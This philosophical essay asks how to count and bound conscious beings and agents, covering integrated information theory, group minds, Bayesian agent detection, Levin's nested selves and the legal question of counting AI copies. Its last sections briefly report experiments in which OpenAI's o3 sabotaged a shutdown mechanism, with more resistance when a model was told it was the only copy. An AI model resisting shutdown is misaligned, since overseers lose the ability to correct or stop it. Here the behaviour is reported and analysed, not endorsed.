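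Unity leads to the measure. The present state of a system constrains what its own last state could have been and what its next state will be. To find out whether the system does this as a whole, we cut it into parts that no longer influence each other, see how much of the constraint disappears, and repeat this for every possible cut. The least damaging cut determines the *integrated information*, φ. In outline,

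$$\varphi(S) = \min_{\Psi} D(S, S_\Psi),$$

where S with the subscript Ψ is the system after the cut Ψ, and D is how much the cut reduces the system's hold on its own past and future.

Suppose we add a chair to the woman's brain and treat the two as one system. A cut between them loses almost nothing, so φ is close to zero. This measure therefore avoids the problem of the room full of furniture, where 1,024 candidates could all answer letters.

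φ depends on whether parts affect each other, not on how well they match. Two lamps on the same timer always go on and off together, so they score high on the statistical measure of integration in Weinbaum and Veitas's ratio. But φ for the pair is zero, because neither lamp affects the other. It is still zero if the timer is included, because the lamps have no effect on the timer.

A larger system doesn't automatically score higher either. According to Albantakis and colleagues, adding units can increase the difference a system makes to itself, but it also dilutes the system's power to bring about any particular state. This works somewhat like a penalty on size, except that nobody has to choose λ. The theory also treats everything outside the candidate system as a fixed background, so we don't have to decide what life support to give a brain before scoring it.

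The fourth property, definiteness, leads to the rule called *exclusion*. Of overlapping systems, only the one with the highest φ counts. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of waking up in a white room. The experience includes the wall, the bed and one's body. It isn't limited to the left half of the scene, and it doesn't extend to the wall behind one's head. They infer that whatever gives rise to the experience must also have a definite border, which they place around the most integrated set of units. Defenders of the theory add that φ measures how much something exists as one thing, and that only the overlapping candidate with the most existence in this sense really exists.

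The white room example shows that the sleeper's experience has one border when she wakes, but it doesn't rule out a second experience with a border inside or around hers. If the left half of her brain had its own experience, that experience would also be definite, and she couldn't detect it by examining hers.

### Two brains and a cable

As an example of exclusion, suppose Marta and Joss connect their brains with a cable. Each brain has a φ of 10, with or without the cable. These values are invented, since nobody can calculate φ for a human brain.

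| Connection | Marta's brain | Joss's brain | Both together | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | Marta and Joss, separately |
| Weak | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Marta and Joss, separately |
| Strong | 10 | 10 | 12 | Only the pair |

Without a cable, a cut between the two brains loses nothing, so the pair scores 0. With a weak cable, the cut loses only the little that passes through the cable. Each brain still has a higher φ than the pair, so the pair doesn't count. With a strong cable, every cut loses at least 12, including the one through the cable. The pair now has a higher φ than either brain, so one large mind exists and neither Marta nor Joss is conscious any longer.

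A rule that chose the smallest system with a φ of at least 5 would pick Marta and Joss separately in every row. Exclusion gives the same result until the pair's score passes 10, then picks the pair instead. If the cable raises that score from 9.9 to 10.1, the number of minds under exclusion drops from two to one.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that we have no good reason to expect a sharp change like this when minds merge gradually. They also mention that their computer and its 200 robots might make up 202 minds, one for each part and one for the whole system, which exclusion rules out. A defender can reply that φ is a number, so one system's φ is either higher than another's or it isn't. That reply is fair if the theory is well supported on other grounds, but then the sharp line follows from the theory and isn't evidence for it.

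Exclusion also prevents your brain and the pilots inside it from both being conscious in Block's example. If any pilot's brain is more integrated than yours, your brain can't be conscious as a whole with that pilot inside it. If yours is more integrated than any of theirs, the pilots lose consciousness when their ships become part of your brain, though they go on steering and presumably talking as before.

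### Could a country be conscious?

Putnam wanted to avoid attributing minds to swarms. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that materialists, who think everything is ultimately made of matter, should be more open to group minds than they are.

Schwitzgebel gives the fuller version in *The Weirdness of the World*. He starts with rabbits, which most materialists believe are conscious. He then argues that materialists should also accept consciousness in aliens who behave much as we do, even if their bodies are very different. He imagines visitors who look like woolly mammoths. They learn our language, join our companies and love Shakespeare, though they think at about a tenth of our speed. Instead of nerve cells, their heads and humps contain ten million insects, none of which knows who Shakespeare was. If these visitors are conscious,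 then a group of separate creatures can be conscious, and if rabbits are conscious too, the group doesn't have to be very intelligent.

He then argues that the United States has whatever materialists usually think is special about brains. A human brain has about a hundred billion nerve cells with around a thousand connections each, which makes a hundred trillion connections. The country has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about a hundred million light-sensitive cells. If we count one three-hundredth of what those cells receive as information from other people, we get

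$$\frac{(3 \times 10^8) \times 10^8}{300} = 10^{14},$$

which is also a hundred trillion. Schwitzgebel accepts that a large flow of information isn't enough, since a computer download could match it. But the country also uses information to pursue goals and keep track of itself. Its army goes around mountains instead of crashing into them, its census counts its residents, and its diplomats tell other countries what it wants.

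The estimate is generous, because it treats looking at a wall as receiving a message from whoever built it. It also measures how much information passes between people, whereas φ depends on how much the system would lose from its least damaging cut. A country could lose very little from that cut even if a great deal of information flowed through it. Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't need an exact number, though, since mice have fewer than a hundred million nerve cells and may be conscious too.

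Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional, so we could accept that the country is conscious, reject materialism, or look for some condition that people meet and countries don't. He prefers not to choose among these. An anti-nesting principle is an obvious candidate for the third option, since it would rule out a conscious America on the grounds that Americans are conscious.

### One more vote

Schwitzgebel thinks Putnam and Tononi barely defend their principles. Putnam offers only the example of the bees. Tononi appeals to Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more things than we need, and to the oddity of supposing that two people in conversation form a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that Tononi's theory already attributes a little consciousness to a photodiode if it integrates a little information, so its defenders can't rely on ordinary intuitions about the conversation. He also doubts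 that Occam's razor settles questions about parts and wholes, since it is unclear, for example, whether a hydrogen atom is an unnecessary extra once we have accepted its proton and electron.

He then describes an election with a great many questions on the ballot. If organised in the right way, it could integrate as much information as we like across the whole electorate. At some point, one more vote would raise the country's φ above that of every voter's brain. By exclusion, all the voters would then lose consciousness at once, though they would keep walking and talking and would still say they were conscious if asked.

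In an earlier post, *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, Schwitzgebel (2012) concludes that the principle replaces one set of counterintuitive results with another. Accepting it also means giving up the idea that beings with similar behaviour, reports, abilities and evolutionary history shouldn't differ radically in whether they are conscious.

A principle has a problem if it makes a person's consciousness depend on larger structures that she may know nothing about, or on things inside her that are too small to affect how she works. Under Putnam's proviso, for instance, you might lose consciousness because a tiny conscious creature took over the job of one of your nerve cells.

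Exclusion handles the case of the tiny creature better. The creature would rule out your brain only if it were more integrated than your brain, and even then the rest of your brain, without that one cell, would probably still count. The same reasoning doesn't help with the election, because the most integrated system there is the whole country, which includes every voter's entire brain and leaves no part outside that could still count.

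Defenders of the theory can first point out that an ordinary election wouldn't do this. A voter sends in a ballot and gets little back, so cutting one voter off loses very little, and the least damaging cut sets the score for the whole country. Schwitzgebel needs an election with rich influence in both directions, such as one where everyone's questions depend on everyone else's answers. That makes the example stranger but not impossible.

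Albantakis and colleagues mainly reply by rejecting behaviour as a guide to consciousness. They start from experience, so they have no reason to assume that two systems that behave alike are equally conscious. If the electorate has become the most integrated system, its experience has a single border, which encloses everyone. The last ballot then didn't affect the voters from outside, because no separate conscious system remained once it arrived.

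This is consistent, but it fits awkwardly with another part of the theory. Albantakis and colleagues hold that consciousness must exist for the system itself, whatever an outside observer thinks, and that units outside a system are only background to what it is. Yet whether Marta is conscious depends on how her φ compares with that of a system that extends far beyond her. Her brain could be in the same state, with the same φ of 10, before and after the change.

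The theory's predictions might still give us reason to accept it. Albantakis and colleagues want it to explain why consciousness depends on some parts of the brain more than others, and why consciousness fades in dreamless sleep while the brain remains active. Schwitzgebel allows that such success could justify a postulate with little direct support. Evidence about which brain regions matter could support exclusion within a single brain. It is much harder to see how anyone could test exclusion on an electorate, because the voters would give the same answers whether or not they were conscious.

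### From consciousness to agency

Exclusion is attractive for finding agents because it needs no threshold and never accepts two overlapping systems. For example, it couldn't return 120 overlapping groups of seven ships, though it would give no answer if those groups tied for most integrated.

We could apply this rule by comparing agency scores instead of φ, but then the planet and the island again tie for the highest score, ahead of the woman who lives there. Comparing φ itself would not measure agency, because a system's competence doesn't always match its integration, as some of Albantakis's animats showed.

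The argument from definiteness depends entirely on consciousness. A woman waking in a white room can tell that her experience includes the bed and leaves out the wall behind her, but Otto can't tell in this way whether his notebook is part of the agent that walks to the museum. A judge can also be an agent at home and part of a group agent in court without any difficulty. Putnam's bee example is somewhat less persuasive for agency too, since someone who is sure that a swarm feels no pain may still be willing to say that it looks for a new nest. Occam's razor still applies to agency, but only as a reminder not to credit the swarm with a search that we can fully explain by describing the bees.

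Reasons that concern explanation carry over much better. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (Kammerer, 2015) defends a narrower principle than Putnam's. In Schwitzgebel's summary, a larger system isn't conscious if the only reason it acts conscious is that some of its parts consciously represent it. On this principle, a country wouldn't be conscious if it sends diplomats only because its citizens think of it as a country with interests. The mammoths might still be conscious, as long as their insects don't know they are part of a mammoth.

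Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls a principle like this restricted, because it forbids nesting only under certain conditions. He objects that it may not exclude actual groups, and asks why a part's knowledge should prevent the whole from being conscious. That is a good objection to a principle about experience, but the connection is easier to see for agency. If a country aims to defend its coast only because its citizens want to defend it, we have some reason to credit the aim to the citizens.

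David Chalmers suggested a related objection to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. The country's abilities may come mostly from its people's abilities and only slightly from how the people interact. If two clever pilots in a mammoth's hump steered it by talking to each other, it would seem wrong to credit the mammoth with a mind in addition to theirs. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may come mostly from its visual system, but the rabbit is still conscious.

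We can treat these two cases differently if a part defeats the whole only when it explains both the aims and the competence of the whole. The rabbit's visual system explains how the rabbit spots the snake but not why it runs away. If one of the mammoth's pilots makes all the decisions, she defeats the mammoth. If neither pilot could manage without the other, the mammoth is in the same position as a court with several judges. The condition also gives the right answer for the traveller made of ships, because no pilot in your body influences where you want to go.

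Schwitzgebel's objection about distant changes also applies to agency, in a different form. Agency can depend on what lies outside the agent, as when Otto finds the museum partly because Manhattan has a regular grid. But it would be strange if Marta stopped being an agent while she went on planning, choosing and closing the sluice gate exactly as before. Defenders of integrated information theory can answer that behaviour is poor evidence of experience, but this answer doesn't work for agency, because most definitions of agency concern what a system does. Suppose the cable between Marta and Joss carries only their argument about the valley, but carries enough of it, fast enough, to make the pair more integrated than either brain. Exclusion would then make the pair the only agent, and no agent on the island would want the valley flooded.

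## Counting agents wherever it improves prediction

Marta might not count as an agent under exclusion, but she would be just as easy to predict. To work out where the sluice gate will be at noon, we should still ask what she wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its behavior. In the *physical stance*, we use its materials and the laws of physics instead. This works better for planets orbiting a star, but the intentional stance usually works better for animals.

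We might count something as an agent if treating it as one lets us predict its behavior better than the alternatives do. Counting one agent doesn't rule out counting another. A company's aims may best predict its prices, and its manager's aims may best predict where she has lunch, so we can count both as agents.

### Two ways to describe a triangle

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. At each step, a system receives an input x and returns an output y. They compare two classes of description:

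- A *device* description is a rule that gives the probability of each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far.
- An *agent* description names a goal and derives the probability of each output from how well it serves that goal.

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the difference. Newton's laws directly give the curve that a falling stone follows. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A game-playing computer is much simpler to describe as an agent. For example, part of the go program AlphaGo picks good moves without looking ahead. Described as a device, that part is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at go"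 is very short.

Each class contains many descriptions, and each description has a weight. Let M_d(y | x) be the average probability that the device descriptions gave to what the system actually did, and M_g(y | x) the same average for the agent descriptions. If the two classes start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

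Because these are weighted averages, a perfectly fitting description with a tiny weight adds little to its class's average. The agents may also make mistakes. Each chooses one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise, and the calculation averages over different values of ε.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, and choosing one of four moves in each gives 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) fixed rules. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better, and a score lower by 1 multiplies the odds in favour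 of that description by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
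| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The straight path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The path to the blue balloon gives even higher odds, despite being slow and indirect, because that balloon is so hard to reach by only reacting to walls.

We can attribute the path that changes direction to an agent or a device, depending on whether we expect agents to switch goals. Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If it has to keep one goal throughout, the agent description's score rises to 92.1, which is worse than the device description's.

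The random path shows another limit of the method, which can only classify things as devices or agents. It classifies the triangle as a device because that description scores better than the agent one, but both fit poorly. A fair four-sided die gives any path of 100 moves a score of 100 ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either score in the table.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective, since it depends on the observer's knowledge and starting assumptions. But the method also depends on a boundary, because they assume "a clearly identified system". Their simulator lets an experimenter dictate the triangle's moves, and a triangle that someone steers to the magenta balloon gets the same score as one that finds its own way. As with the ships that a controller steers from the shore, the test detects behaviour that suits an agent but doesn't identify which system is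 the agent.

### Does the planet predict anything more?

We can still use the idea to compare boundaries by trying several and seeing which ones help us predict what happens. Suppose we have a detailed record of a year on the planet with one inhabitant. We can measure each description by its total length L, the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to record whatever it failed to predict. The figures here are invented.

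| Description | Bits to state it | Bits to correct it | Total L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Physics, with the planet as an agent | 1,300 | 4,000 | 5,300 |
| Physics, with the woman as an agent | 1,300 | 2,500 | 3,800 |
| Physics, with both as agents | 1,600 | 2,500 | 4,100 |

If we compare the planet only with physics, it looks like an agent, because treating it as one saves 4,700 bits. But what we want to know is whether it still helps once we have modelled the woman. We can define the extra gain from a whole W as

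$$G(W) = L(\text{parts}) - L(\text{parts and } W),$$

and count W as a further agent only if G(W) is positive. For the planet it is 3,800 − 4,100 = −300. Calling the planet an agent takes 300 bits to state and predicts nothing that the woman's goals didn't already predict.

Describing the woman as the agent predicts the record better than describing the planet as the agent, because the record is detailed. We can guess where the next footprint will appear if we know that she sleeps in the hut and fishes on the reef, but not if we know only that the planet tends to keep its roof mended. If the record contained only the state of the roof and the level of the water tank, the two descriptions would predict it equally well, just as the room and the woman did when we had only the letters.

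We can also miss an agent if we only have a record of ordinary days. The valley's daily cycle, including Marta's part in it, fits a short device rule that the gate shuts in the morning and opens in the evening. Marta's goal becomes useful for prediction when a fallen branch jams the gate and she goes to fetch a saw. Marta and Joss as a pair have no goal that would help us in the same way, because Joss would rather leave the branch where it is.

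### The observer who knows everything

G(W) has a more serious problem. If our model of the parts is good enough, treating the whole as an agent can never improve our predictions. Someone who could track every citizen of a country would gain nothing by also treating the country as an agent, but the same would be true of the woman for someone who could track every cell in her body.

Orseau and colleagues run into a mathematical version of this. Suppose the device descriptions include every computer program, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. Some of these programs contain an interpreter, which takes a goal and works out the best actions for it. So anything that we can describe as an agent, we can also describe as a device by adding the interpreter. If the interpreter is c bits long, then roughly

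$$-\log_2 M_d(y \mid x) \le -\log_2 M_g(y \mid x) + c.$$

However long we watch, the agent descriptions can never lead by more than about c bits.

One remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well as length, which adds a penalty for hiding an agent inside a device. But Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then start to look like an agent, because the agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time their planning takes. They suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily, for example by squaring each goal's weight.

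The woman is therefore an agent for observers with limited time and computing power, including everyone who has met her. But the same limits favour counting large groups as agents, since nobody can model 300 million people one by one. It would be inconsistent to exclude the country by assuming an observer who knows everything about its citizens, but include the woman by assuming one who knows little about her cells.

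### How far a self reaches

The biologist Michael Levin accepts that agents exist at many levels, and his test takes the observer's effort into account. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) arranges systems by *persuadability*, the kind of method that works best for changing what they do. We have to rewire a clock, but we can change a thermostat's setting without knowing how it will reach the new temperature. Rewards and punishments work on many animals, and a good argument sometimes works on a person. We find out where a system belongs by experiment. The right way of relating to it gives the most prediction and control for the effort and knowledge we put in. Attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat doesn't improve either, while trying to control a dog nerve by nerve would take an impractical amount of effort.

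On this view, selves can be nested and can overlap. Levin (2023) argues in *Bioelectric networks* that all intelligence is collective, because each of us is a group, like a termite mound. On his account, a huge number of cells together produce a person's goals, preferences and memories, which belong to the whole and not to its parts.

Levin's evidence comes partly from how bodies grow. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other structures experimenters had moved to the wrong places. The structures moved along unusual routes, still formed largely normal frog faces, and then stopped. When experimenters graft a salamander's tail onto its side, the tail slowly turns into a limb. The cells behave as if they had a target, which belongs to the group because a single cell has no face or limb length.

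Levin also points to experiments on how embryos distinguish left from right. If researchers interfere with the process, an embryo may end up with two left sides, or with its sides swapped. But all the cells on one side make the same random choice, so neither side is a mix of left and right cells. He treats this as cells deciding as a unit. The tadpoles are better evidence of agency, because a common signal could make the cells agree, whereas the tadpoles' organs reached the same result from starting points that no ordinary tadpole has.

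Levin draws the boundary of a self around the events that it can measure, model and try to affect, which he calls its cognitive "light cone". The woman's would include the reef and the dry season several months away, while a bacterium's would cover a much smaller region and a much shorter time. Because this boundary encloses what a self deals with rather than what it is made of, the reef can be in the woman's light cone without being part of her.

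Marta and Joss also have nearly the same light cone, since both care about one valley over one growing season. We can't tell from the boundary alone that there are two of them, so we have to look at their goals. The boundary is more useful for comparing a whole with its parts. The lone woman's planet pursues nothing beyond her own reach, but a group of cells that builds a limb pursues something far larger than any cell does. Levin mentions that astrobiologists may one day have to decide what counts as an individual in an alien ecosystem. He thinks they should look for boundaries that prove useful in context, not for a sharp line.

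If usefulness is the only standard, it's hard to say where agency stops. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites Levin's argument that even memories can count as agents. It sets aside this broad sense, in which a thermostat or a cell is merely "agent-like", and uses a stricter definition. Levin thinks a system that knows something differs from one that merely "knows" it only in how much including the knowledge improves a model.

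*Notes on Compositional Agency* reads him as claiming that a system with a given score for agency consists of parts that score slightly less. If that is right, the minimal-agent rule has a problem, because it will always choose something that only just qualifies as an agent. Suppose the score falls by 0.02 with every step inwards. A person who scores 0.88 then has a part 19 steps down that scores 0.50. With θ at 0.5, the rule picks that part and excludes the person and everything in between.

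### Five hundred ants and two cracks

An ant colony is the usual example of a group that seems cleverer than its members. Suppose 500 ants need a new nest, and there are two cracks in a nearby rock, one dry and one damp. Each scout visits only one crack. Scouts that find the dry crack spend a long time leading other ants there, while those that find the damp one soon give up. After a few hours, most of the traffic goes to the dry crack and the colony moves in.

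No ant has compared the two cracks, so no ant prefers one to the other. A short rule predicts what each scout does, so the scouts look like devices, at least for this task. The colony is easier to predict from a goal. We could test this by pouring water into the dry crack halfway through and draining the damp one. If the colony usually switches to the newly dry crack, someone who assumes that it wants a dry nest will predict its choice about as well as someone who follows all 500 ants, and with much less work. By Levin's standard, that would be good evidence that the colony is an agent.

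We would have evidence against this if the colony always chose the nearer crack, wet or dry, or if one experienced ant visited both cracks and led the others. In the second case, that ant would explain the aim and the competence, so we should draw the boundary around it.

Here the predictive view and the smallest-boundary principle roughly agree, as long as no single ant is an agent. If each ant turns out to be one, perhaps because it can find its way home from unfamiliar places, the principle excludes the colony, as it excluded the biosphere, even though the colony's choice of nest remains just as easy to predict.

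### Merging two agents into one

If agents can contain agents, it would help to have a theory that describes the larger agent and its parts in the same terms. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that nobody yet has a good mathematical formalism for this, and asks for one that treats every level as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent.

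The AI researcher Richard Ngo has tried to develop a theory of this kind, in which an agent is a coalition of smaller agents. He starts from a problem with the standard approach, in which an agent maximises the expected value of some quantity. Suppose Marta and Joss want to merge into a single agent that shares out ten barrels of water, and each of them values every barrel equally. The merged agent maximises a weighted average of what they want. If Marta gets m barrels and her weight is w, that average is

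$$w\,m + (1-w)(10-m) = 10(1-w) + (2w-1)\,m.$$

No value of w makes the merged agent respect both Marta and Joss. It gives Marta all the water if w is above one half, gives Joss all of it if w is below one half, and is indifferent to who gets it if w is exactly one half.

The example depends on every barrel being worth the same. If the tenth barrel is worth less than the first, as is usual with water, the merged agent will share out the water. Someone who valued every barrel equally might also accept a coin toss for all ten. Ngo answers that such deals are fragile, because whoever loses the toss has a strong reason to back out, and both sides have a reason to lie about what they want while bargaining.

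He suggests that a coalition could instead take its beliefs from the prices in an internal prediction market and its goals from a vote. Votes can be inconsistent, as List and Pettit's judges found, so the coalition would need a way around that. One possible voting procedure draws a ballot at random. If Marta and Joss each have one vote on the water level, each wins half the time. Suppose each values a win at 1, a loss at 0 and a half-flooded valley at 0.6. The random ballot is then worth 0.5 to each of them, so both should switch their votes to the half-flooded valley.

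The pair would then have an aim that neither started with. If they defended that water level against storms and thirsty cattle, we would predict the valley much better by treating them as one agent, though we could still predict each separately. We had no such evidence when they were just opening and closing the gate. Ngo describes the theory as tentative, and it remains to be shown that agents who bargain over how to decide would usually settle on anything like it.

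### Are agents only on the map?

Some people go further and deny that the world contains any boundaries. In the online discussion *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, which concerns how to define the goals of a trained AI system, a user called jbkjr argues that agents and environments "can only exist in a map, not the territory". jbkjr's reason is that everything is entangled with everything else, so we can't really separate a person's atoms from those of her surroundings and put them somewhere else. On this view, people share the concept "agent" because they have built similar models of the world. jbkjr offers this as a strong intuition and knows of no formal proof.

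Edouard Harris agrees that we draw boundaries on maps and that they are all somewhat arbitrary. But he points out that if we ask what a system's goal is, someone can fairly ask which system we mean. Every definition also relies on a map, so relying on one is no special objection to boundaries. jbkjr accepts that the division between agent and environment can be a useful fiction, but doubts that we could ever specify it clearly. For example, it is hard to say exactly where "I" ends.

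Harris also describes a proof that an experimenter could work out what an agent was trying to maximise, up to a change of scale, by watching what it did in every possible environment. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and has the same finite set of states and actions in every environment. The second assumption means that somebody has already fixed the boundary, so the result can't distinguish the woman from a room that passes everything through to her.

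Harris's other suggestion, which is more helpful here, is to draw a boundary, see what goals fit the system inside it, then try other boundaries and look for patterns. On the lone woman's planet, we could start with a line around the island and gradually tighten it. The goals we found would stay much the same until the line reached her, and would disappear once it left her out. We would choose which lines to try, but not where the goals disappeared. If we drew a line around Marta and Joss together, we would find no steady goal, but we would find one if we drew a line around each of them separately.

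Another participant in the discussion gives a reason to be wary of theories that fail when the agent's boundary is redrawn. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, predicts its surroundings by assuming that some computer program could produce them. No program can compute AIXI itself, so it can't predict its own future actions in the same way. It has to plan them separately, and only up to an arbitrary point in the future. This limit comes entirely from putting a hard boundary between the agent and everything else, and Harris agrees that such a framework is fragile.

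### Seventeen copies and a router

If several boundaries are useful, we may have to choose between them according to our purpose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, consider what the law should do when an AI system causes harm. In their story, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult another company's model, a group of small, cheap models checks the router, and a smart speaker coordinates with them all. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI approved the connection.

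The original assistant and its copies could be one agent or eighteen, and the other models could be separate agents or parts of a larger one. Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin identity*, which connects each action to a human responsible for it, from *thick identity*, which divides the AIs themselves into agents with stable and coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because people often can't foresee or monitor what their AIs do, just as a shop can't prevent every crime by its staff.

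They count agents by looking for beliefs and desires that work together to produce actions. Counting bodies doesn't help, since a single conversation with an AI may run on many chips in different countries. Counting copies isn't enough either. If all eighteen assistants want only a faster connection and don't care which of them provides it, there is a good case for counting one agent. If each wants to be the one that finishes its task, there may be eighteen. Many human goals are like this too. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro won't be satisfied if a friend does it.

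Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand over her savings before a court can seize them. The law has to punish both twins to deter them, and for that purpose they are one agent. On this view, the boundary belongs wherever a penalty will change what the agent does.

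There is a little evidence on how AI systems themselves draw the boundary. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt described them as the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. That is one explanation, but changing "yourself" to "the machine" affected only o3, and models can be sensitive to wording for many reasons.

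Since it is so hard to find coherent agents among swarms of copies, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure that would encourage them to form. An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. The human owners register publicly, which settles thin identity.
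2. They give a digital certificate to an AI manager, and the A-corp acts only when someone uses that certificate.
3. The manager can pass limited powers to other AIs.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages out of its own money and computing power.

AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager has good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that the survivors will each pursue a coherent set of goals, and that the threat of damages will therefore influence whichever AIs are in charge. Courts would never have to decide whether the seventeen copies were one agent.

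This approach creates boundaries instead of finding them, and it depends on competition working well. An A-corp with muddled goals might survive for years if it had a profitable monopoly, and it could do a lot of harm in the meantime. The problem raised by the twins could also recur. Arbel and colleagues claim that A-corps can govern AIs that care about their copies as long as those copies are inside the same A-corp. If copies with a shared goal ran two A-corps, one could take the legal risks and go bankrupt while the other kept the money. A court would then have to consider the copies' shared goal as well as the registered boundary.

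An A-corp might be the right unit for a court collecting damages, but it wouldn't help Anthropic decide what to keep when it shuts down a model. Arbel and colleagues discuss Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which it made partly because a model may resist being shut down. If all conversations with a model share one set of goals, keeping the weights might reassure it. If each conversation is a separate agent with its own task, the agent that resisted could be lost even if the weights were kept.
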